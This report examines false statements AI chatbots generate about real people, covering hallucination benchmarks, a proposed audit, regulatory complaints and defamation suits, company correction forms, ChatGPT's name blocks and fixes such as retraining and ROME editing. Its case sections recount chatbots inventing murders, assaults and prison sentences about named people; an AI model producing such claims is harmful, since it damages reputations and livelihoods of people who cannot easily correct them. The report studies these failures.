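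Later in 2025, OpenAI published results on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies that a model writes. With web browsing on, about 1% of the claims from its GPT-5 reasoning model were false, compared with 5.7% for o3. The gap between that 5.7% and o3's 33% on PersonQA doesn't show that browsing removed most of the errors. The two tests ask different questions, and a biography contains many easy claims, which lower the percentage that are false.

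The same test can give very different error rates depending on whether it counts claims or responses. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, but 22% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. The rate per response is more informative for someone whose biography is accurate except for a false criminal conviction.

### WikiMem

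*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents WikiMem, the most detailed method for testing what a model has learned about a named person. WikiMem is built from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database related to Wikipedia, and has more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation to blood type.

WikiMem does not ask the model questions. It feeds in complete sentences, such as "Nora Ellwick's occupation is accountant", and measures how improbable the model's own calculations make each one. The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which adds up the improbability of every token $w_t$ given the tokens before it:

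$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The software then swaps in 100 false values, such as "nurse" or "carpenter", and ranks them against the true one. Simply picking the sentence with the lowest NLL would favour common occupations, whoever the person was. To correct for this, the software repeats the calculation with scrambled versions of the name and with the generic subject "this person". In the version Staufer ran, the generic term cancels out of the formula, which leaves

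$$s(v) = \text{average NLL with scrambled names} - \text{NLL with the real name}$$

for each value $v$. Suppose "accountant" has an NLL of 6 with Nora's name and 9 on average with scrambled names, so its score is 3. If "carpenter" has 8.5 and 9, its score is 0.5. The model counts as having memorised Nora's occupation if "accountant" scores higher than all 100 false values. A random ranking would put it first about 1% of the time.

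Staufer tested 15 models with freely available weights, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people from Wikidata. Half of the people had a large web presence and half a small one, judged by the length, page views and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. For each person he used five facts (occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship), each worded in eleven ways.

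Fame made a clear difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known ones. The effect of size was less consistent, as the results for lesser-known people show:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4.4% (410 million weights) | 9.5% (12 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 11.7% (8 billion) | 18.3% (30 billion) |
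| Llama 3.1 | 22.4% (8 billion) | 18.7% (70 billion) |
| Mistral | 13.5% (7 billion) | 6.9% (24 billion) |

Staufer concludes that memorisation increases with model size, but here the larger model did better in only two of the four families. The 24-billion-weight Mistral model had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, perhaps because its developer had filtered the training data. When larger models ranked the true fact first, they tended to do so by a wider margin than smaller ones.

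These percentages come from a strict count, which penalises a model if it gets a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. The paper describes the count in two slightly different ways, as the share of wordings that succeed and as a requirement that all of them succeed. If one successful wording is enough, the small Llama model's rate for well-known people rises from 38.8% to over 80%, so wording matters as much here as in the invented table about Nora.

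A low WikiMem score means only that a model has little reliable information about the person. A chatbot in that position might invent something or might decline to answer. Even the "lesser-known" people had Wikidata entries, which most people do not. Staufer also found that putting other true facts about the person before the test sentence lowered every model's scores, so the details that would help a human researcher tell two Nora Ellwicks apart did not help here.

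### People who checked their own names

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted WikiMem so that ordinary people could try it on themselves. They recruited 303 adults from 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person entered their full name, picked three of 50 traits and typed in the true answers. The tool then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o sentences with a broken-off last word, such as "Nora Ellwick's eye color is bl", and asked it to repair them. For each trait it tried the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random two-letter beginnings, in up to five wordings, and ranked the words that came back. The participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct, but accuracy varied enormously between traits:

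| Trait | People who chose it | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |

GPT-4o did well on traits that have few possible values or are strongly linked to a person's name, but badly on nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for those who thought it did not.

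Staufer and Morehouse doubt that the model was guessing the most common value, because it was also fairly accurate for less common traits such as blue eyes. But the eye colour result is weaker evidence against guessing than it looks, because the tool had supplied the first two letters of the true answer. "Blue", "brown" and "green" all start with two consonants, and the random beginnings, as the paper describes them, always included a vowel, so "bl" could only have come from the true answer.

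The 55% error rate for guesses doesn't measure how often a chatbot would make false statements either, because the tool instructed the model to produce a word. A chatbot asked about Nora's height can reply that it doesn't know.

The choice of traits is a bigger limitation. In a separate survey of 155 people, Staufer and Morehouse found that participants worried most about a model producing their phone number, home address or medical conditions. But when people could choose what to test, fewer than 3% picked phone number or medical condition. Only three of the 303 people tested criminal convictions, and the model's top guess was right for one of them. The study has almost no data on the kind of claim that could lose someone a job. Even so, 72% of participants wanted AI models to erase or correct the personal data they generate.

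Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, tested free-form answers instead. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), he gave the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from several companies and marked the errors himself. He lists results for 33 models, queried between April 2025 and February 2026. Thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Others gave him the wrong university, research tools he had not written or awards he had never won. xAI's Grok 4 made nine errors, and one of OpenAI's open-weight models made at least ten.

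His results show that a model can write about a little-known person without inventing anything, but some of the perfect scores may be due more to leaving out details than to knowing them. Six of the thirteen error-free models used the phrase "I don't have", which suggests that they left out at least some details. That may be fine for Nora, who would presumably prefer a short answer to a false one. However, Monperrus used only one prompt and mostly ran it once per model. He also has academic publications and no known namesakes, so someone with a common name and no public career would be a much harder case.

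### Guessing rates and error rates

Tests of what AI models say about people have not kept up with new models, so more recent evidence has to come from general factual tests. One is AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share $h$ of the rest, then

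$$\text{wrong answers as a share of all questions} = (1-a) \times h$$

A model that gets 80% of questions right and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest is wrong on 12% of all questions. One that gets 40% right and guesses wrong on 25% of the rest is wrong on 15%, even though it declines to answer more often.

The guessing rate matters more for private individuals. If a model has no information about Nora, $a$ is close to zero and the share of wrong answers is close to $h$. A model that guesses half the time when it doesn't know would give false answers to about half the questions about her. But AA-Omniscience is not about people, and developers may train their models to be more careful about private individuals than about subjects like chemistry, so a model's guessing rate on the test is not an estimate of how often it is wrong about someone like Nora.

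### What a population audit would need

No study has yet taken a random sample of the public, helped each person review what AI systems produce about them and confirmed the errors, as the FTC tried to do for credit reports in 2012. The methods for such an audit mostly exist, but AI systems raise some problems that the FTC did not face.

The first problem is whom to sample. The FTC could draw names from the credit bureaus' databases, but an AI company has no list of the people its model might describe. Researchers would need an outside source, such as a population register or a credit bureau's files. They would also need enough private individuals with common names and enough people who share a name with someone notorious, because existing tests barely cover either group. Serious false claims may be rare, so the sample may need to be large. If one person in a thousand is the subject of a false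 criminal allegation, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody affected.

Shared names also complicate the questions. An answer about the other Nora's fraud conviction may be true if the question is only "Who is Nora Ellwick?", but it is false if the question gives Nora's town and profession. An audit should test both versions, report them separately, and record whether the answer mentions that several people have the name. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that adding details helps to identify the right person but can steer a model towards stereotypes.

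Because people avoid testing sensitive topics, the researchers conducting the audit should ask every system the same questions about crime, debt, health and professional misconduct for each participant who consents. Direct questions may prompt claims that would not otherwise come up, so the researchers should report those results separately from answers to open questions such as "Who is she?" They should also ask the same questions about invented names. If 3% of answers about nonexistent people mention a conviction, a similar rate for real people probably reflects general guessing rather than anything the model has learned about them.

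Asking ten questions 20 times on each of four systems, with web search on and then off, would produce 1,600 answers per person, far more than anyone would read. Software could reduce them to a list of distinct claims, which the person would go through once with a trained helper. The software could then count how often each false claim appears. The counting looks feasible. When Monperrus gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a list of known errors, it found 87.5% of those in the biographies, and almost everything it flagged was a real match. But this method can't find false claims that are missing from the list, so a person would still have to check a sample of the full answers.

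Participants know where they were born, but they may have forgotten an old debt or have a reason to deny a conviction. Researchers should check serious claims against court records and other documents, at least in a random subset of cases. The FTC found this too expensive for credit reports, but it might be cheaper here if only a small share of participants had a serious claim to check.

Magnussen and Böhme usefully classify the confirmed errors as mistakes of fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context or inference. If a chatbot describes Nora, a forensic accountant, as the defendant in a trial where she testified, it has her role wrong. Reporting her namesake's conviction as hers is an error of identity, and reporting a conviction as if it still stood after a court overturned it is an error of time. Magnussen and Böhme also argue that a benchmark should count only the errors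 a model introduces, not those it copies from its sources. That makes sense for comparing models, but an employer who reads a false claim may reject Nora wherever the error began. An audit of harm to people should count both kinds of error and record the source of each where possible.

Finally, the results would quickly go out of date. The FTC took years to complete its study, and AI companies now replace their leading models within months. Researchers could rerun the same questions on each new model and use software to count how often it repeated claims already found to be false. The people concerned would have to review any new claims.

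## What happened to people who tried to get AI output corrected

Most of the evidence on what happens when people ask for AI output to be corrected comes from individual disputes, six of which are documented well enough to follow. Three people in Europe complained to data protection regulators, and three in the United States sued.

| Person | False statement at issue | Formal step | Latest known result |
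|---|---|---|---|
| Lukasz Olejnik | He wrote works that don't exist | Complaint in Poland, 2023 | No decision by March 2025 |
| Max Schrems | Wrong date of birth | Complaint in Austria, 2024 | Pending in Ireland, late 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | He murdered two of his sons | Complaint in Norway, 2025 | Pending in Ireland, January 2026 |
| Mark Walters | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | Lawsuit in Georgia, 2023 | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
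| Robby Starbuck | He committed sexual assault and other crimes | Lawsuit in Delaware, 2025 | Judge let the case proceed, July 2026 |
| James Keene | He is serving life for murder | Lawsuit in Illinois, 2025 | Judge let part proceed, September 2026 |

### Three complaints in Europe

Besides the right to rectification, the GDPR gives people a right of access, which lets them ask a company what data it holds on them and where the data came from. The company normally has a month to answer either kind of request and can take two more months if the request is complicated. Anyone unhappy with the answer can complain to a national data protection regulator, but the GDPR sets no deadline for the regulator's decision.

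Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security researcher, found that ChatGPT credited him with works he had not written. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, he describes asking OpenAI what data it had about him, how it had obtained them and what it did with them. The correspondence lasted three months, and he found the replies ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. At one point OpenAI tried to satisfy him by blocking ChatGPT from generating data about him, which was not what he had asked for.

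Olejnik filed a complaint in August 2023, and the Polish regulator began investigating the next month. It had not reached a decision a year and a half later, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). His account does not mention whether the invented works stopped appearing.

The second complaint concerned a much simpler fact. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind the privacy group noyb, confirmed to Fortune that he was that person (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused, saying that it could not correct the date and could filter it out of answers to prompts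 containing his name only by filtering out everything else about him too. OpenAI also did not tell him what data it held or where the false date had come from. A credit bureau would probably have corrected the date after seeing his passport, but OpenAI had no entry to change.

noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024. The group's case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows what happened next. In May the Austrians tried to broker a settlement. In June OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his access request, which noyb thought was still incomplete. In September the Austrians decided that the case was not theirs alone, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, passed it to a complaint-handling unit. So the complaint took almost nine months to reach the people who would handle it. Nineteen months after filing, noyb still listed it as pending, with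 no further entries. The log doesn't record whether ChatGPT still gets the date wrong.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case was far more serious. When Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so a neighbour could easily have believed it. He said in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) that he was most frightened by the "fact that someone could read this output and believe it is true".

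noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and retrain its model to eliminate inaccurate results, and to consider a fine. The announcement mentions no earlier request from Holmen to OpenAI.

By then, the false story had already stopped. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person, and the answers no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI made the same point in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, saying that his complaint concerned a version it had since improved with online search. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. (Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data at all.)

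Holmen is the only one of the three whose false statement is known to have stopped, and OpenAI stopped it with a change for all users, not in response to his complaint. The correction may depend on web search, because when ChatGPT answers without searching, it again relies only on its weights. No one has published repeated tests, with search on and off, that would show whether the false statements have stopped entirely or are just rare.

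The Norwegian complaint also went to Ireland. noyb last heard from the Irish regulator about it in June 2025 and still listed it as pending in January 2026.

### Italy's fine and the court in Rome

Both complaints went to Ireland because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the regulator in that country leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, a date that also determined what happened to a €15 million fine.

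On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about people. Twelve days later, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) lists them. OpenAI had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, an online tool for correcting false statements about them. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to let them have their data erased.

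OpenAI built a form for objections and erasure within weeks. It said it was still researching corrections, and that meanwhile people could use the same form or send an email. By November 2023, it said it would first try to fix an error about someone, for example by training the model further on that point. If this didn't work, it would keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

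That procedure is broadly consistent with what happened to Olejnik and Schrems. Both could have had ChatGPT stop producing information about them, but neither got a correction. Schrems might not have wanted that, because people use ChatGPT to look up public figures. OpenAI also told the Garante that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private and sensitive information, but that it made an exception for public figures.

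The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but none of it was for false statements. €9 million was for training models without first identifying a legal basis, for poor privacy notices and for having no age checks. Another €5.68 million was for not running a public information campaign as the Garante had ordered. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of a data breach.

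The Garante had also accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. But it decided this violation was ongoing, because OpenAI was constantly changing its models and accuracy measures. It therefore sent the accuracy charge to Ireland and kept only the violations it considered finished before February 2024.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court agreed that the Garante had properly opened its case in January 2024. But it held that the Garante should have handed the case over when Ireland recognised the subsidiary a month later, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. The Garante argued that the opinion covered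 only continuing violations, but the judge pointed out that the opinion described its subject as "mainly" such violations, which does not exclude others.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, calls this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement around the launch of AI products. A company could release a product, open an office in another EU country while a regulator was investigating, and so move the case there. But regulators elsewhere had read the rules as the court did. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that other authorities with cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

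The annulment changed little for people whom ChatGPT has described falsely, because the accuracy charge was already in Ireland. It did remove what the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the only final enforcement decision of its kind in Europe. No European regulator is known to have made a final ruling on whether a company breaks the law when its chatbot invents something about a person.

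OpenAI defended itself against the accuracy charge partly by saying that it warns users, inside ChatGPT and elsewhere, that answers may be wrong. According to the Garante, a task force of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that companies should give such warnings, because users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate. The task force also concluded that a warning does not release a company from the duty of accuracy.

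### Walters v. OpenAI

A court in Georgia gave OpenAI's warnings much more weight in a defamation case. Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In the United States, the person suing must usually show that the defendant communicated the statement to somebody else ("publication") and was at fault. A private person usually has to show only carelessness, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

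In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had come across such inventions before and established within 90 minutes that this summary was also invented. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports little evidence that the claim spread further.

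Walters sued OpenAI without asking it for a retraction. OpenAI argued, among other things, that it had not published anything. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" that helps users create content they own. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* describes her order as a single page with little explanation. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Tedone, reviewing the case in July 2026, treats the ruling as standing and mentions no appeal.

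Cason gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own, and none of them was OpenAI's argument about publication. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the main passages.

She first found that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the information available to the version he was using.

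Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors. Walters did not challenge that testimony or offer evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and he could not.

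The third reason was that Walters could not recover any damages. He admitted that the false claim had caused him no loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it reveals little about stronger ones, and that seems right. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about Nora Ellwick, is falsely told that she was convicted of fraud, believes it and rejects her. She can show that a reader was deceived and that she lost a job as a result, and as a private person she doesn't need to prove actual malice. The disclaimer would probably still be on the employer's screen, but a judge could not rule against her on the ground that the employer doubted the answer.

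Nora would still have to prove carelessness, which could be difficult. The court looked at what other companies in the industry do, and Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that standard itself. She would also have to find out about the chatbot's answer, and nobody has to tell her that it influenced the decision unless it counts as a consumer report under the FCRA.

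Disclaimers may become less effective as people come to trust AI more. Tedone argues that it will become harder to claim that a reasonable user does not read a chatbot's answer as fact. The number of people who read a statement could matter more in some countries than in others. In England, a person must show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, which is hard if only one person read it and did not believe it.

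### Two lawsuits against Google

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over answers from its AI products, mainly Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. He alleges that the answers falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. According to his complaint, he contacted Google about the Spencer claim in 2023, but the company did not fix it, and a different Google model produced false assault claims in 2025. When he sued, Google told reporters that most of his claims concerned Bard errors that it had worked to address in 2023.

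Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google on 24 July 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim, so she did not rule on whether Google had defamed Starbuck.

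To show fault, Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Surprisingly, Adams would not rule out, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, that an AI tool can examine its own programming. But the chatbot's answer is very weak evidence of what Google did. A model produces statements about its own training in the same way as its statements about Starbuck, and he is suing because those were false. Google's internal records would be much better evidence, and the ruling gives him a chance to ask for them.

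Starbuck had more success with Meta, which he sued in April 2025 after its chatbot generated a false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta executive Joel Kaplan publicly apologised and admitted that the company's earlier fix had not solved the underlying problem. Meta settled that August and made Starbuck an adviser on political bias in AI. He is a well-known campaigner with a large online following, so his case is a poor guide to how a company would treat someone like Nora.

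James Keene's lawsuit concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Keene was in prison for a drug offence in the 1990s when the FBI recruited him to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. He wrote a book about it, which Apple turned into the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. One overview cited Wikipedia, although he says the article contained no such claim. The system had probably merged information about him with information about Hall, who is serving a life sentence.

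Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a small news website's account of his latest court filing. Google had not yet responded to that filing when the article appeared, and nobody has proved its allegations.

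In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, let part of the case go ahead. Google had argued that its summaries were only starting points for research and carried a notice that AI "may include mistakes". Durkin found that the two sides disagreed about whether the notice had appeared, so he could not dismiss the case on that ground. He treated Keene as a public figure for this dispute, so Keene must prove actual malice.

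That requirement makes Keene's warnings to Google central. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a retraction and could not show that anyone there knew about the false statement before Riehl read it. Keene says that Google knew from May 2025. On 14 October 2026 he amended his complaint to add statements from after that date:

| Date in 2026 | What Keene alleges an AI Overview stated |
|---|---|
| 15 June | He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
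| 8 July | He was a successful drug and gun dealer |
| 27 September | He was a drug-dealing "kingpin" |
| 28 September | He received ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons |

If the June entry is accurate, Google's system repeated essentially the same false claim more than a year after Keene first reported it. That would be the best evidence in any of these cases that telling a company about an error may not stop it. It would not necessarily prove actual malice, because Google might have tried to fix the error and failed. A jury would then have to decide whether continuing the summaries after that was reckless.

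The later entries are harder to judge because they are closer to the truth. Keene did go to prison for a drug offence, but he says he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons offence and was never a kingpin. An AI system can keep producing new mixtures of true and false details, whereas a lender that reports a debt twice sends the same entry each time. Courts have not settled whether a warning about one false statement also counts as a warning about a different one on the same subject. If it doesn't, someone in Keene's position would have to find and report each new version.

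Publication is also less of an obstacle for Keene than it might have been for Walters. In his amended complaint, Keene names people who he says saw the same or similar summaries, and he describes the summaries as accessible to tens of millions of users a day. That figure can't be the number of people who searched for him, but even a few readers who believed the summary would distinguish his case from Walters's.

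### What the companies' forms promise

Most people are more likely to use whatever form or email address the company provides than to sue or wait years for a regulator. In its 2024 privacy policy, OpenAI invited people to request a correction if ChatGPT gave false information about them, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI faces a complaint in the EU* (2024). OpenAI has a separate form for asking it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers.

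OpenAI checks each request made through its removal form and weighs the person's privacy against public interests such as access to information, according to the terms quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. OpenAI warned that submitting the form does not guarantee removal and that it might not process incomplete forms.

In April 2024, OpenAI explained more clearly to the Garante what it does when it grants an erasure request. It stops ChatGPT from returning the information in conversations and filters it out of the data used to train future models. It doesn't change the current model's weights. When someone asks for a correction because a news article is out of date, OpenAI said it addresses the problem by telling users when each model's training data ends. This would do little for Nora if a court had overturned her conviction, because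 an employer who read the date still wouldn't learn about the appeal.

The other large developers offered similar channels in 2025, on terms that they can change at any time:

| Company | What a person could ask for | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Correction, or removal from ChatGPT's answers | To consider the request, with no guarantee of removal |
| Google | Correction of false personal data in Gemini's answers, where local law gives that right | To handle the request under the applicable law |
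| Anthropic | Correction of false personal data in Claude's answers | A reasonable effort, which might fail for technical reasons |
| Meta | Access to, or correction or deletion of, third-party data about them used for its AI | To review the request under local law |

Meta asked people to supply a prompt that had produced their personal information and a screenshot of the answer. This gives staff something to reproduce, but a person who learns of a false answer from a job interviewer may not have the prompt. The same prompt might also produce a true answer the next time, and staff could wrongly conclude that an intermittent error had gone away.

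The wording in the right-hand column lets each company decide what counts as success. Credit bureaus must delete what they cannot verify. None of the four companies promised to stop a false statement merely because the company had no evidence for it, or to retest its system afterwards and report how often the statement still appeared. The GDPR's deadlines apply to requests from Europeans whatever the form says, but a company can meet them by refusing the request on time.

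### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, stop when it reached the name and display an error message. People soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some of them had an obvious connection with false statements or data requests. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal at a company owned by the country's central bank, but ChatGPT described him as one of the guilty. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 threatening to sue for defamation, but he did not take the case to court. Turley, an American law professor, had written in 2023 about ChatGPT's false claim that he had sexually harassed a student. Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, took part in its decision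 to fine OpenAI and had reportedly asked the company to erase his own data.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon removed that block. It did not publicly explain each of the other blocks. Hood's was most likely an output filter of the kind that OpenAI had described to the Garante as its second choice when it could not correct an error. Software developers who used OpenAI's models without going through ChatGPT could still get the models to produce the blocked names, which suggests that the block was in ChatGPT and not in the models' weights.

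The filter probably stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false bribery claim about Hood in ordinary conversations, but it also stopped ChatGPT from explaining that he had exposed the scandal. Because the filter matched only the name, it affected everyone who shared it. A company with an employee named Brian Hood could not have ChatGPT draft a letter to him, and a different David Faber could not get help with a CV with his name at the top. None of these people had asked OpenAI for anything, and the error message did not tell them why the conversation had ended. ChatGPT could also stop partway through summarising a web page that contained one of the names.

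OpenAI's remedy for one Brian Hood in effect applied to everyone with his name. More precise filters might avoid this, but someone has to decide which Brian Hood a user means, and that can't be determined from the name alone.

### Selection in the published cases

The people in these disputes are a very unrepresentative sample of those whom AI systems describe falsely. Schrems leads a privacy group, and Olejnik is a data protection expert whose lawyers worked for free. Walters told the court that his radio show reached 1.2 million listeners in each quarter-hour. Starbuck and Keene are public figures too. Only Holmen resembles Nora, but noyb represented him, and his story was shocking enough for the BBC to cover.

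Someone who fills in a form and gets a false statement corrected has little reason to tell a journalist, and no reason to sue. This can make the published record look much worse than the companies' actual performance. Suppose that a share $f$ of correction requests fail and that a failed request is $k$ times as likely as a successful one to become public. Then the share of public cases that are failures is

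$$\frac{kf}{kf + (1-f)}$$

If only 10% of correction requests fail, but failures are a hundred times as likely as successes to become public, 92% of the public cases will be failures. If 50% of requests fail, that share rises to 99%. So we can learn very little from a public record made up almost entirely of failures about whether the true failure rate is closer to 10% or 50%.

Many failures also stay hidden. Most people never see what a chatbot tells others about them. Some who do see it will give up after one unhelpful reply, as half of the participants with unresolved credit disputes in the FTC's study planned to do. Nobody knows whether these hidden failures outnumber the corrections that were never publicized.

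A lack of complaints can also mislead. When OpenAI argued for a lower fine in Italy, it told the Garante that it had received no complaints or data requests between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and March 2023, so users had presumably suffered no harm. But OpenAI also confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened, and many of them would not have known it could say anything about them.

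A single well-documented case can still show what is possible. noyb's log shows that a complaint about a date of birth can remain undecided for nineteen months, and the blocked names show that a company can stop a chatbot from discussing one person in a way that harms others. Researchers would need the companies' own records to learn how often requests succeed. OpenAI told the Garante that a dedicated team reviews erasure requests, so the company presumably knows how many it receives and grants.

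## Experiments in changing what a model says

If an AI company accepts that its chatbot has made a false statement about Nora Ellwick, it can retrain the model on changed data, edit the weights that produce the statement, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. It can also leave the weights unchanged and control the text given to the model or shown to the user. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but mostly on publicly downloadable models with at most 32 billion weights. They cannot edit the larger models behind the leading chatbots, so the results may not apply exactly to those models.

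### Retraining on changed data

The most thorough way to eliminate a false document's influence is to remove the document from the training data and train a new model from scratch. As Staufer explains, this requires access to all the data and is expensive for a language model, unless the developer divided the data in advance so that retraining involves only one part of it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, consider the cost too high for individual deletion requests. But a developer about to train its next model anyway can leave out a few documents at little extra cost. The main drawback is then the wait for the new model.

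The developer also has to find the documents. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out how hard it is to work out what is in them. A false news story about Nora might survive in summaries, translations and forum posts, some of which misspell her name.

Retraining seems to do little harm to what a model says about other people. For *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), researchers removed some invented authors from a model's training data, retrained it, and then asked about Jaime Vasquez, an invented author they had kept. Like the original, the retrained model described him as a true-crime writer. However, a retrained model can still make up claims that appeared in none of its training documents, and retraining without the false story does not add any true information about Nora.

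### How ROME edits a fact

Model editing changes a small part of a trained model's weights so that it states a different fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. Each layer of a language model updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. They recorded these vectors while the model completed sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then reran the sentences with random noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered as much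 as 8.7 points on average. Most of that effect passed through a part of the layer called the feed-forward module.

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these modules as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is a vector that the module computes from the name. The value $v = Wk$ is the vector the module outputs, which contains the information the model can retrieve about that name.

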